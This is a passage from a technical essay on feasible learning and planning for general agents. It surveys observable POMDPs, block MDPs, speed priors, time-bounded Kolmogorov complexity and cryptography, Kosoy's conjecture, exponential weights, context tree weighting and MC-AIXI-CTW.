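γ can be zero even when any two states produce clearly different signals. Suppose the hidden state is a pair of bits, and each signal reveals one bit, chosen at random, along with its position. Any two states give clearly different signals, but an agent that believes the pair is 00 or 11 with equal probability expects exactly the same signals as one that believes it is 01 or 10 with equal probability, so γ is zero. Golowich and colleagues show that planning can still take exponential time in POMDPs that satisfy only the pairwise condition, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables.

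Observability helps because it makes old information unnecessary. For example, two inspectors listen to the same idling machine, which does not wear while it idles. One is 90% sure that it works and the other only 10% sure. Each quiet round multiplies both inspectors' odds that it works by four. After three quiet rounds they are at 99.8% and 88%, and after five they are both above 99%, so their starting beliefs hardly matter any more.

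A single signal can also increase the disagreement between two beliefs. If the inspectors start at 90% and 99% and hear a rattle, their beliefs move to 69% and 96%. The theorem therefore concerns averages. Golowich and colleagues measure disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A transition cannot increase this divergence, because the same transition acts on both beliefs. A signal reduces it on average by the divergence between the two predicted signal distributions, and observability ensures that these predictions differ whenever the beliefs do.

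This argument alone gives slow convergence, so the agent might need to remember more steps than the episode contains. A finer analysis gives an exponential rate. If one belief is correct and the other starts out uniform over the S states, their expected difference after t steps is at most S·(1 − γ⁴)^t.

The planner can therefore forget everything except the last L actions and signals, and act as if its belief before them had been uniform. These windows are the states of an ordinary MDP, and backward induction finds a policy for it. L only has to grow with the logarithm of SH/ε, where H is the length of an episode and ε the acceptable loss. With A actions and O signals, the running time is

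H · (O·A)^(C·log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

for some constant C.

Running times like this are called quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. For example, n^(log₂ n) is about 2 × 10¹³ for n = 100, which is far more than n² but far less than 2ⁿ. Halving γ multiplies the exponent in this bound by sixteen, so the guarantee is of little practical use for noisy sensors. Golowich and colleagues have a second bound whose exponent grows only with 1/γ², but it squares the logarithm.

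Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no planner can do much better on this whole class, because the exponent of the running time must grow at least in proportion to log(SAHO/ε)/γ. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even when γ is fixed.

Learning is also feasible in quasi-polynomial time. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives an algorithm that estimates the MDP of recent windows from experience. This requires the agent to visit every hidden state it can reach, without seeing which state it is in. The algorithm looks for a small set of policies whose signal distributions can be combined, with bounded weights, into the signal distribution of any other policy. Observability ensures that the distributions over hidden states combine in the same way, so a random mixture of these policies reaches every state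 that any policy can easily reach. The estimated MDP is inaccurate at first and may miss some states, so the algorithm repeats the process, each time either finding a missed state or showing that the estimate is good enough. The amount of data needed is also quasi-polynomial, and the paper leaves open whether a polynomial amount would be enough.

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, relax the observability condition for planning. They call a POMDP ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current signal alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The two-bit example has γ = 0 but is ½-decodable, since the agent can guess the bit it does not see. Observability implies decodability, with ρ at least a constant times γ². A linear programme finds the largest ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the largest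 γ is NP-hard.

Their planner works even when the distant past matters. If each guess of the state is right with probability ρ, at least one of the last few dozen guesses was probably right, but the agent doesn't know which. If it knew, it could start from that state and compute its exact belief from what happened afterwards. So the planner tracks the recent history and a probability distribution over when the last correct guess occurred. For fixed ρ, planning again takes quasi-polynomial time, and the lower bound for observable POMDPs also applies.

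Beliefs can also converge for nearly the opposite reason, because the environment's past soon stops affecting its current state. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) studies learning when the disagreement between two beliefs shrinks after every signal, a property it obtains from transitions that mix the states and from signals that are noisy enough. This property does not suit environments in which an agent has to remember something for a long time.

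### Exploring is harder than predicting

A camera can produce more images than any table could list, even if the situation it films is simple. Block MDPs model this case. They have few hidden states, and each image can come from only one of them, so a fixed function, the decoder, maps every image to its state. If the agent knew the decoder, it would face a small MDP, but it knows only that the decoder belongs to some class, such as neural networks of a certain size.

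The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, the length of an episode and the logarithm of the number of decoders. It does not depend on the number of possible images. The problem is computing time, since trying every network of a given size is infeasible. In practice, people train networks by supervised learning and hope that this is good enough. The theoretical counterpart of this training is regression, which here means predicting a label from an image. The label, such as a future reward, has an expected value that depends only on the hidden state.

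*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that efficient regression is not enough for efficient exploration. The assumption concerns learning parities with noise, the problem of finding a secret subset of bits from examples that give the subset's parity but are often wrong. The assumption is that if the given parities are wrong with probability ½ − δ, the time needed to find the subset grows faster than any fixed power of 1/δ.

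A two-step example shows how this separates the two tasks. The hidden state is a random bit b, and the agent's action either flips it or leaves it alone. Each signal contains a random string, a parity bit, and an encrypted copy of b. The parity bit is the parity of a secret subset of the string's bits, flipped if b is 1 and then flipped by noise with probability ½ − δ. The encrypted copy ensures that the signal determines the state. To reach state 0 reliably, the agent has to work out b, which requires the secret.

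A regression learner gets labels that are correlated with b. Adding the label to the parity cancels b and leaves an ordinary noisy parity. If the labels are right with probability ½ + η, this noisy parity is right with probability ½ + 2δη. The exploring agent has no labels, and apparently the best it can do is add the two parities from the same episode. This also cancels b but combines the noise from both parities, so the result is right with probability only ½ + 2δ². With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.25, the regression learner's parities are right 50.5% of the time and the explorer's 50.02%.

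In this small example, random actions reach both states half the time. The full proof uses longer episodes, in which random actions explore poorly, to show that exploration can take longer than regression by any polynomial factor.

The theorem is about exploring without a reward. For agents that do seek reward, Golowich and colleagues assume strong pseudorandom permutations, which are essentially secure ciphers, and construct block MDPs that no efficient agent can learn, even with a regression solver. Regression is also hard in these environments, but the solver doesn't help because the agent cannot produce labels worth predicting. A regression solver is enough, however, if the agent starts with data that covers the environment, if episodes last one step, or if the transitions are deterministic.

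Rohatgi and Foster (2025) show in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* that, under a mild condition on the decoders, exploration in block MDPs is feasible exactly when the learner can solve regression on pairs of images, where the label depends on the hidden states behind both. Such regression lets the agent learn, for instance, how its actions lead from one image to another. If the agent can return at will to any image it has seen, as in a simulator, regression on single images is enough.

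Polynomial time is also possible when signals are almost perfect. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) considers block MDPs in which a small perturbation of size δ makes the signals unreliable. With a memory of L steps, its learner loses at most (8δ)^(L/3) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, and runs in polynomial time for any fixed L. If δ is smaller than a suitable power of the problem size, a fixed L is enough. If δ is constant, L has to grow with the logarithm of the problem size, and the running time is quasi-polynomial again.

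### How close this comes to a frugal prior

Observable POMDPs narrowly miss two of Kosoy's requirements. Planning and learning take quasi-polynomial rather than polynomial time, and the lower bound for planning means that no algorithm will plan in polynomial time for the whole class. If quasi-polynomial time counts as feasible, the planning requirement could be considered met for tabular POMDPs with reasonably informative observations. The learning requirement would still need more work, because these learners restart after every episode. Jin and colleagues say that an earlier method for POMDPs without resets needs an amount of data exponential in a certain horizon time, and that this is unavoidable without further restrictions.

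As with UCRL2, none of these guarantees depends on how simple the environment is. One could add a simplicity prior, but the learners above would not learn simple environments any faster.

The class falls furthest short on the richness requirement. A POMDP can represent noisy sensors and hidden causes, which an MDP with visible states cannot, but observability requires the current signal to carry information about every difference between hidden states. An agent in one room usually gets no signal about what is happening in the next room. The T-shaped maze from the previous section violates the condition because nothing the agent sees in the corridor indicates where the goal is.

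Decodability helps only a little. Guessing the state correctly with probability ρ requires at least ρ·S different signals, so for a fixed ρ the number of signals must grow at least in proportion to the number of states. In the room with a hundred switches, an agent that must guess the positions of all the switches correctly with probability at least one quarter can have no more than two switches completely hidden. Even with every switch visible, the room would have far too many states for any of these algorithms.

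## Weighting all short programs under a time limit

Unlike a table, a short program can describe the room with a hundred switches, and AIXI's prior already favours short programs. The obvious way to make this prior feasible is to limit the programs' running time.

### The Solomonoff prior

Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, reads its program from a series of coin flips. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that its output starts with the string x:

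M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of program p in bits and the sum runs over the programs that print x. After seeing x, a learner predicts the next bit by comparing M(x0) with M(x1). If x is 01 repeated fifty times, the shortest programs that continue the pattern are shorter than those that break it, so they dominate the prediction. This works for data from any computable source. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, if a predictor that knew the source would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a multiple of √E.

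M(x) is not computable, but a computer can approximate it from below by running every program for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell when it is close, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print x. A quantity is limit computable if some program's successive guesses converge to it, even if we can never tell how close they are. Leike and Hutter argue that a model of the perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer can even approximate it.

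Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but AIXI's choice of action is not. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and a series of estimates may never establish the tie. The other is that the usual definition of expected reward over an infinite future counts only histories that go on forever, and it is very hard to determine which programs never stop producing output. Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable agent by changing this definition and accepting any action within ε of the best. Even this agent may take arbitrarily long to settle on an action.

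### Charging programs for their running time

In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it together with a variant of their own. Up to a constant factor, a program p that takes t steps to print x adds 2^(−2|p|)/t to the probability of x under Schmidhuber's prior, and 2^(−|p|)/t under the variant. In the variant, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps therefore has about the same weight as a 30-bit program that takes a thousand.

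If an efficient program generates the data without randomness, a learner that uses the variant as its prior makes a number of errors that grows only like log n over n predictions. If the source is random but its probabilities are easy to estimate, the learner's extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the source grows at most like √(n log n). Schmidhuber's prior has the first guarantee, but Filan and colleagues suspect that it lacks the second, because a program that prints a random sequence has to contain the random bits, and Schmidhuber's prior penalizes the program twice for each bit.

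Both priors take far too long to compute. The algorithm that Filan and colleagues give for Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in n, and the one for their variant takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior to within a small relative error. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to build a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the algorithm assigns the lower probability. This sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so a learner using the algorithm should make only about log n errors on it. But the learner would get every bit wrong, which is a contradiction.

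This argument needs no cryptographic assumption, and it applies to any predictor meant to learn every polynomial-time sequence. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing a time limit for the hypotheses in advance. If they may take only n² steps, the argument doesn't rule out a learner that takes n³ steps per prediction, because the sequence on which that learner fails takes about n⁴ steps to compute and can lie outside the class. Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that such a learner can run in polynomial time if the length of the hypotheses also grows only like log n, since there are then only polynomially many programs to consider. After a million observations, log₂ n is about 20, and a computer can try all million 20-bit programs but not all 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. A larger class therefore needs some structure that lets the learner add up the weights without going through every hypothesis.

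Hutter's own time-bounded version of AIXI also tries every program. The designer chooses a maximum length l and a maximum time t per round. Before it starts, the agent searches for proofs that programs within these limits never overestimate the reward they will get. In each round it runs the programs that passed and follows the one with the highest estimate, so it does at least as well as any of them. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives a running time proportional to 2^l·t per round, after a setup time that is exponential in the maximum length of the proofs. With l = 100, the agent is about 10³⁰ times slower than the programs it runs. Ideally, an agent would take time t and be at least as intelligent as every program that does, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concedes that such an agent may not exist.

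### Telling a cipher from noise

Even with a fixed time limit, exact inference would break cryptography. Let Qᵗ(x) be the probability that a universal computer prints x within t steps when its program consists of t random bits. Sampling from this distribution is easy, since a computer can flip t coins and run the result for t steps. But a Bayesian learner needs the probability of the next bit given the earlier ones, which requires comparing values of Qᵗ.

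Suppose that a pseudorandom generator expands a 256-bit seed into 10,000 bits, that a 5,000-bit program can run it in fewer than t steps, and that some fast algorithm computes Qᵗ. The algorithm would give away the generator's output as follows:

1. If x is an output of the generator, the generator's code and the seed together form a program for x that is 5,256 bits long. So Qᵗ(x) is at least 2^(−5,256).
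2. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2^5,256 strings can have a probability that high. A truly random string of 10,000 bits is one of them with probability at most 2^(−4,744).
3. Anyone who can compute Qᵗ(x) can therefore compare it with 2^(−5,256) and tell the generator's output from random bits almost without error.
4. By definition, no polynomial-time test can do this to a pseudorandom generator. If such generators exist, no polynomial-time algorithm computes Qᵗ.

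A rough estimate of Qᵗ would be just as damaging. The threshold exceeds the typical probability of a random string by thousands of factors of two, so an error by a factor of a million would hardly matter.

Predicting the generator's output one bit at a time is no easier. A Bayesian learner that gives the true explanation a weight of 2^(−5,256) has a total surprise of at most 5,256 bits, where the surprise at an event of probability q is log₂(1/q). Guessing a million bits of output at even odds would give a surprise of a million bits, so the exact Bayesian learner must predict almost every bit with confidence. But Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit of such generators. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to explain why randomness depends on the observer's computing power.

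Exact inference is therefore intractable if pseudorandom generators exist. Useful learning may still be possible, because a learner that treats the generator's output as coin flips predicts it about as well as any polynomial-time learner can.

### Time-bounded complexity and one-way functions

Complexity theorists study the same difficulty through a close relative of Qᵗ, the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ(x). Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that does so within t steps, where t is a polynomial in the length of x. Kᵗ is tiny for a million zeros and almost certainly about a million for a million coin flips. It may be a few thousand for a million bits from a stream cipher, but nobody knows a fast way to discover this without the key.

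Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every polynomial-time algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least 1/p(n) of the strings of length n. The standard for success is this high because a trivial algorithm already does well. For a string of 1,000 bits, the answer "1,000" is correct to within about 20 bits for all but one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that an algorithm only slightly better than such trivial estimates would break all one-way functions.

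The one-way function constructed from the hardness of Kᵗ takes a program and a number ℓ as input, runs the first ℓ bits of the program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and the result. This is easy to compute. Inverting it for a given ℓ and x means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints x. Anyone who could nearly always do that could find Kᵗ(x) for most strings x by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until an inversion succeeded.

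The other direction starts from the test for generators. An algorithm that computed Kᵗ correctly for every string would distinguish any pseudorandom generator's outputs from random strings. But a generator's outputs are normally a minute fraction of all strings, so an algorithm that is correct for most strings could be wrong for exactly those outputs. Liu and Pass therefore build a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed and keeps almost all of the seed's randomness. It has so many outputs that an algorithm cannot be wrong about most of them and still be right about nearly all strings.

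If one-way functions exist, it is also possible for a sequence to have a short description but be hard to predict. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) proves that, under this assumption, the time-bounded complexity of an infinite sequence does not determine how well a polynomial-time gambler can do by betting on its bits. Without time limits, the corresponding measures of compression and betting agree.

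### Prediction in a world without cryptography

If one-way functions make inference hard, inference might be easy without them. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested this in 1990 but did not publish a full proof. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) proved a version in which a short, efficient program randomly generates a second program, which then generates the data sequence. A polynomial-time algorithm that learns to predict most of these sequences exists if and only if one-way functions do not.

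Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, give an algorithm that works for every efficient source, but they need a stronger assumption. They assume that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the complexity of every string x of length n, with a result that is almost always between

K(x) and Kᵗ(x) + O(log n).

The estimate may be lower than Kᵗ(x), but only if a slower program could compress x further. The assumption would hold if NP problems were easy on typical inputs, so it may hold even if P ≠ NP. However, it rules out pseudorandom generators, and therefore one-way functions, because the estimate would distinguish a generator's output from a random string. The estimate has to be low for the generator's output, because Kᵗ is low, and high for the random string, because K is high.

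In this setting, an unknown randomised program of s bits runs for at most t steps and prints a sequence of n-bit strings, which can depend on each other in any way. In each round, the learner sees the strings so far and produces a randomised guess at the next one. It succeeds if the distribution of its guess gives every event a probability within ε of the event's true probability given the past strings. The learner has to succeed in a fraction 1 − δ of rounds on average.

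Under the assumption, a single algorithm achieves this for every source in time polynomial in t. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs s·n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) rounds. A second algorithm needs only s/(ε²δ) rounds, but it must be given the total number of rounds in advance and its running time is t^(O(1/δ)). For a 1,000-bit source with ε = δ = 0.1, these formulas give 10¹⁴·n² rounds for the first algorithm and a million for the second. Hirahara and Nanashima also show that even a learner with unlimited computing time needs a number of rounds proportional to s/ε² + s/δ, so for a fixed δ the second algorithm uses as few rounds as possible, up to a constant factor.

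The statistical part of the proof goes back to Solomonoff. A random program is identical to the source with probability 2^(−s), so a learner that predicts with Qᵗ accumulates at most about s bits more surprise in total than one that knows the source. For a 1,000-bit source and a million rounds, the extra surprise averages at most about 0.001 bits per round, so most predictions must be nearly correct.

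The computational task is to sample from these predictions. A crude method is to run random programs and keep those whose output starts with the history. If the history is 20 bits long, roughly one program in a million will pass, but if it is 1,000 bits long, the learner would almost never find one that passes. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore let the random programs read most of the history as input and require them to reproduce only the most recent part. The crude method is fast if this part is only a few bits long. For longer parts, they use a better sampler whose running time is exponential in the string's computational depth, which is the gap between how far the string can be compressed within the time limit and how far it can be compressed without one. Strings of zeros and strings of coin flips are both shallow, but a string that a short program can produce only after a very long computation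 can be deep.

An efficient source can print a deep string only if its code contains something deep, so the depth of the whole sequence is usually at most about s. If this total is divided among the parts of the sequence, the sampler will be fast in most rounds. To show that it is, Hirahara and Nanashima need a chain rule, meaning that describing each part given the earlier parts takes about as many bits in total as describing the whole sequence at once.

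Without time limits, this rule is a classical theorem. Longpré and Mocas proved in 1993 that the rule for two parts fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. For example, about 2,000 bits are enough to describe two random 1,000-bit primes and their product. Describing the product first also takes about 2,000 bits, and the primes then seem to require hundreds more, because nobody knows a fast way to factor the product. Hirahara and Nanashima prove a time-bounded chain rule under their assumption, with a small loss for each part.

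The theorem therefore assumes that one-way functions do not exist, and it does not provide a learner if they do. Without one-way functions, secure private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators would all be impossible, and few cryptographers think they are.

Hirahara and Nanashima also show, without any assumption, that a polynomial-time algorithm can predict a source's next bits accurately if and only if an efficient algorithm can compress the source's output block by block to nearly the theoretical minimum, using the earlier blocks as advice. A cipher's output fails this compression test even though a short program generates all of it, because the earlier output gives no practical help in compressing the next block. Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a family of polynomial-time algorithms that can predict any source predictable in polynomial time. The theorem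 covers only a fixed level of accuracy and predictions of one bit at a time, and they say that a large hidden constant may make the algorithms too slow to use.

### Kosoy's conjecture about seeds

Kosoy used to think that a time-bounded Solomonoff prior could not be the frugal universal prior, because inference with it is NP-hard. (This depends on the version of the problem, since nobody knows whether approximating Kᵗ is NP-hard.) Kosoy then noticed that pseudorandom sequences pose a difficulty similar to the password game. A seed is a block of arbitrary bits, like a password, so a guarantee that allows for an agent failing to guess passwords might cover seeds too. Kosoy therefore conjectured that pseudorandomness is the only real obstacle, and that a feasible learner with a time-bounded Solomonoff prior can achieve a regret bound that allows for it.

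Such a bound has to separate structure from arbitrary bits. Sophistication, a concept from algorithmic statistics, does this for programs without time limits. The sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest program Q that outputs x when run on some input y, where |Q| + |y| is within a constant of the Kolmogorov complexity K(x). A thousand coin flips have high complexity but almost no sophistication, because Q can simply print y. If the string instead contains each flip three times in a row, Q is a short program that repeats every bit three times, and y is still the list of flips.

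In the password game, a program for the environment consists of the rules and an n-bit password. Together, the 2ⁿ such programs have about as much weight as a single program of the length of the rules. Ordinary regret compares the learner with an agent that knows both the rules and the password. Kosoy proposes grouping the programs by their shared structure, so that the learner competes with an agent that knows only the rules.

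With a pseudorandom generator, this comparison is still too demanding if the rival has unlimited computing time, because the rival could work out the seed from a few hundred bits of output. Kosoy also proposes an epistemic regret bound, which grows exponentially with the amount of structureless information. A 20-bit seed would then multiply the bound by about a million, which roughly matches the work of trying every seed. For a 256-bit seed, the bound would be too large to provide any guarantee.

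A generator might still refute the conjecture, with either a fixed seed or a random one. A fixed seed counts towards the environment's time-bounded complexity but not its sophistication. The bound then includes the exponential penalty, so a learner that never finds the seed does not violate it. Alternatively, a short program could draw a new seed at random and print the generator's output. This program does not contain the seed, so the bound seems to require the learner to do well. Kosoy's answer depends on how one measures the complexity of a random source. This source is easy to sample from but hard to predict from past observations. If complexity means the length of the shortest fast program that makes the predictions, it grows faster than any polynomial here, and the bound is again too weak for the generator to refute the conjecture.

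Measuring complexity by prediction also avoids the exponential penalty for facts that are arbitrary but easy to observe. A town's street plan may contain thousands of arbitrary bits, but an agent can learn them by walking around. A short, fast program can make good predictions by treating the plan as random and filling it in as the agent explores.

The conjecture is not yet precise, because Kosoy leaves time-bounded sophistication undefined. One candidate is epiplexity, a measure proposed by Finzi and colleagues. Among the models that run within a given time limit, they choose the one that minimises the combined length of the model and the data encoded with its predictions. Epiplexity is the length of this model, and time-bounded entropy is the length of the encoded data. A cipher's output has high time-bounded entropy and very little epiplexity, as the conjecture would require. Finzi and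 colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training curves of neural networks, and find that it correlates with how well the networks generalise to data unlike their training data. They do not derive a regret bound from it.

Kosoy cites a theorem of Liu and Pass as evidence that pseudorandomness is the only obstacle. By this theorem, if one-way functions don't exist, a fast algorithm can compute Kᵗ for most strings. Kosoy admits that this evidence is a lot weaker because it concerns only the average case. Most strings are incompressible noise, whereas an agent's observations are full of structure. Hirahara and Nanashima's theorems are better evidence because they concern predicting structured sequences, and the 2025 theorem covers every efficient source. But it is an open question whether that theorem's assumption is equivalent to the absence of one-way functions or stronger.

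These theorems describe what happens when pseudorandom generators do not exist, but the conjecture has to hold when they do exist. A learner would then have to find the patterns in a world that also contains ciphers. For example, every second bit might come from a cipher while the others follow a simple rule. No polynomial-time algorithm can match the true probabilities for the cipher's bits, so Hirahara and Nanashima's unconditional theorem does not guarantee that their algorithms will learn the rule for the others. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff induction without time limits learns to predict a computable part of a sequence even if the rest is uncomputable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists extending this result to bounded versions of the prior as a research direction.

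Even a proof of the conjecture for prediction would not provide a frugal universal prior, because an agent also has to plan. In Hirahara and Nanashima's setting, the learner's guesses don't affect what happens next. If its actions did, the hypotheses would include the satisfiability game, so a prior over all fast programs would fail the planning requirement unless P = NP. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that ad hoc limits on running time work badly because they are unrelated to how programs are built from smaller parts.

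## Combining very many predictors at low cost

A learner with a prior over programs has to combine more predictors than any computer can run. Prediction with expert advice is a simpler form of this problem. In each of T rounds, the learner follows one of N predictors and then sees how much each one lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best predictor in hindsight. The losses may come from an opponent who knows the learner's method, so no predictor has to describe the world correctly.

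### Exponential weights

The standard method is exponential weights, also known as Hedge. Every predictor starts with weight 1, and after each round the learner updates

w_{t+1}(k) = w_t(k) · e^(−η·ℓ_t(k)),

where ℓ_t(k) is the loss of predictor k in round t and η is a learning rate. The learner follows each predictor with probability proportional to its weight. If the loss is surprise, measured with natural logarithms, and η = 1, the update multiplies each weight by the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, which is Bayesian updating.

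The regret bound comes from watching the total weight W_t, which starts at N. Let L_t be the learner's expected loss in round t. Since e^(−z) is at most 1 − z + z²/2 for any z ≥ 0, and no loss exceeds 1,

W_{t+1} ≤ W_t · (1 − η·L_t + η²/2) ≤ W_t · e^(−η·L_t + η²/2).

After T rounds the total weight is therefore at most N·e^(−η·L + η²T/2), where L is the learner's total expected loss. It is also at least the weight of the best predictor, e^(−η·L*), where L* is that predictor's total loss. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

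L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + η·T/2.

With η = √(2 ln N / T), the right-hand side is √(2T ln N), the bound in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). A tighter analysis halves this bound, and *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) shows that the halved bound is exact for this algorithm. No algorithm can improve on order √(T log N) in the worst case, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018).

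Over T = 10,000 rounds, the regret bound √(2T ln N) is about 372 for N = 1,000 predictors and 1,177 for N = 2¹⁰⁰. The bound roughly triples while the number of predictors grows by a factor of about 10²⁷. But the running time grows in proportion to the number of predictors, because the learner updates every weight in every round.

The predictors can start with unequal weights. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) presents Hedge with a prior π, and the derivation above then bounds the regret against predictor k by ln(1/π(k))/η + η·T/2. A simplicity prior therefore gives a stronger guarantee against simple predictors, whereas UCRL2 gave no stronger guarantee for simple environments. The guarantee also improves if many predictors are nearly as good as the best one, because their weights add up.

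Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, use this effect to explain why neural networks with far more parameters than training examples can still learn well. They consider a Bayesian mixture over all parameter settings of a network, with a nearly uniform prior. Over n predictions, its expected extra surprise compared with the true distribution is at most

n·ε² + log₂(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of all settings whose predictions are within ε² of the truth, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per prediction. If one setting in 2⁵⁰ comes that close, the second term is 50 bits, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion. In a deep network, many settings compute the same simple function, so simple functions have large weights. In a linear model, all functions have roughly the same weight.

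The bound assumes that some setting of the network's parameters is exactly right, and it concerns regret, not running time. Computing the mixture requires integrating over all parameter settings. Feder and colleagues suggest training several networks by gradient descent with added noise and averaging their predictions, but they do not bound how long this takes to approximate the mixture.

### Sums that factorise

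A learner can avoid storing a weight for every predictor if the predictors share parts. Suppose a driver's route passes 100 forks, each with a left and a right road that meet again before the next fork. There are 2¹⁰⁰ routes. The delay on a route is the sum of the delays on its roads, so its exponential weight is a product of 100 factors. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the factors for the left and right roads at fork i, the total weight of all routes is

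(a₁ + b₁) · (a₂ + b₂) · … · (a₁₀₀ + b₁₀₀),

because multiplying this out gives one term for each route. The driver can run Hedge over all 2¹⁰⁰ routes by storing 200 numbers and turning left at fork i with probability aᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ).

Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, applies the same idea to predicting a sequence of bits. Each model is a tree that branches on the most recent bit, then on the one before it, and so on. Branches can stop at different depths, up to a maximum depth D. Each leaf stands for a context, such as "the last two bits were 01", and gives an estimate of the chance that a 1 comes next. If that context has been followed by a zeros and b ones so far, the estimate is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1).

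There are 677 trees of depth at most four, 458,330 of depth at most five, and about 10¹⁸¹ of depth at most ten. Under the prior, a fair coin flip determines whether the tree stops or splits at each node above the maximum depth. Each flip halves the tree's weight, so smaller trees have higher weight.

Let K(s) be the probability that the estimator assigns, one after another, to all the bits that followed context s. The learner computes

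P(s) = ½·K(s) + ½·P(0s)·P(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that look one bit further back. At the maximum depth, P(s) is simply K(s). The term ½·K(s) covers the trees that stop at s, and the product covers every tree that splits there. The product works because any subtree for 0s can go with any subtree for 1s, so the sum over all pairs of subtrees equals the product of two separate sums. At the root, P is the exact Bayesian mixture over all the trees.

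With D = 1 there are only two trees, one that ignores the past and one that uses the last bit, and each has a prior weight of ½. Suppose the sequence starts with a 0, which serves only as context, and continues 101010. The tree that ignores the past counts three zeros and three ones. The other tree assigns probability ½ · ¾ · ⅚ = 5/16 to the three ones that follow a 0, and the same probability to the three zeros that follow a 1.

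| Tree | Probability of the six bits | Weight afterwards | Chance that a 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | 5/1024 ≈ 0.0049 | 1/21 | 1/2 |
| Uses the last bit | 5/16 · 5/16 ≈ 0.0977 | 20/21 | 7/8 |
| Mixture | ½ · 0.0049 + ½ · 0.0977 ≈ 0.0513 | | 6/7 |

A new bit changes the counts only at the D + 1 nodes that match the current context, so each update takes time proportional to D. For D = 96, the learner updates 97 nodes, while the number of trees has about 10²⁸ digits.

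The learner also needs little data when a small tree predicts well. Its total surprise exceeds that of the best tree with fixed probabilities by at most the number of bits needed to describe that tree, plus a term for each leaf. Once there is enough data, this term is about half the base-2 logarithm of the sequence length. For a tree with four leaves, all above the maximum depth, the bound is about 34 bits over a sequence of 10,000 symbols.

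### An agent built on context trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) used context trees to build the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, encodes actions, observations and rewards as one string of bits. It uses the action bits as context but predicts only the observation and reward bits, with a separate mixture of trees for each of these bits.

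The agent plans by using the mixture to simulate possible futures, typically a few hundred or a few thousand per decision. It stores the simulated histories in a search tree. Within the tree, it prefers actions whose simulated rewards have been high on average, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Beyond the edge of the tree, it picks actions at random until it reaches a fixed horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the averages along the path. When its planning time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average.

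The agent started without knowing the rules of any of the nine test games, which included small mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, a three-card version of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. It came close to optimal play on the eight smaller games, needing 2,500 rounds of experience for a maze with a piece of cheese and five million for the poker game. Decisions took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds on a workstation of the time. The agent matched or beat two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every game where Veness and colleagues compared them.

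Search mattered most in a game where one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The agent can listen for the tiger only while sitting and open a door only while standing. The agent earned 3.97 per round on average, whereas a simpler planner, which averaged over random continuations of each action, lost 0.97 with the same mixture. In the Pac-Man game, which has about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

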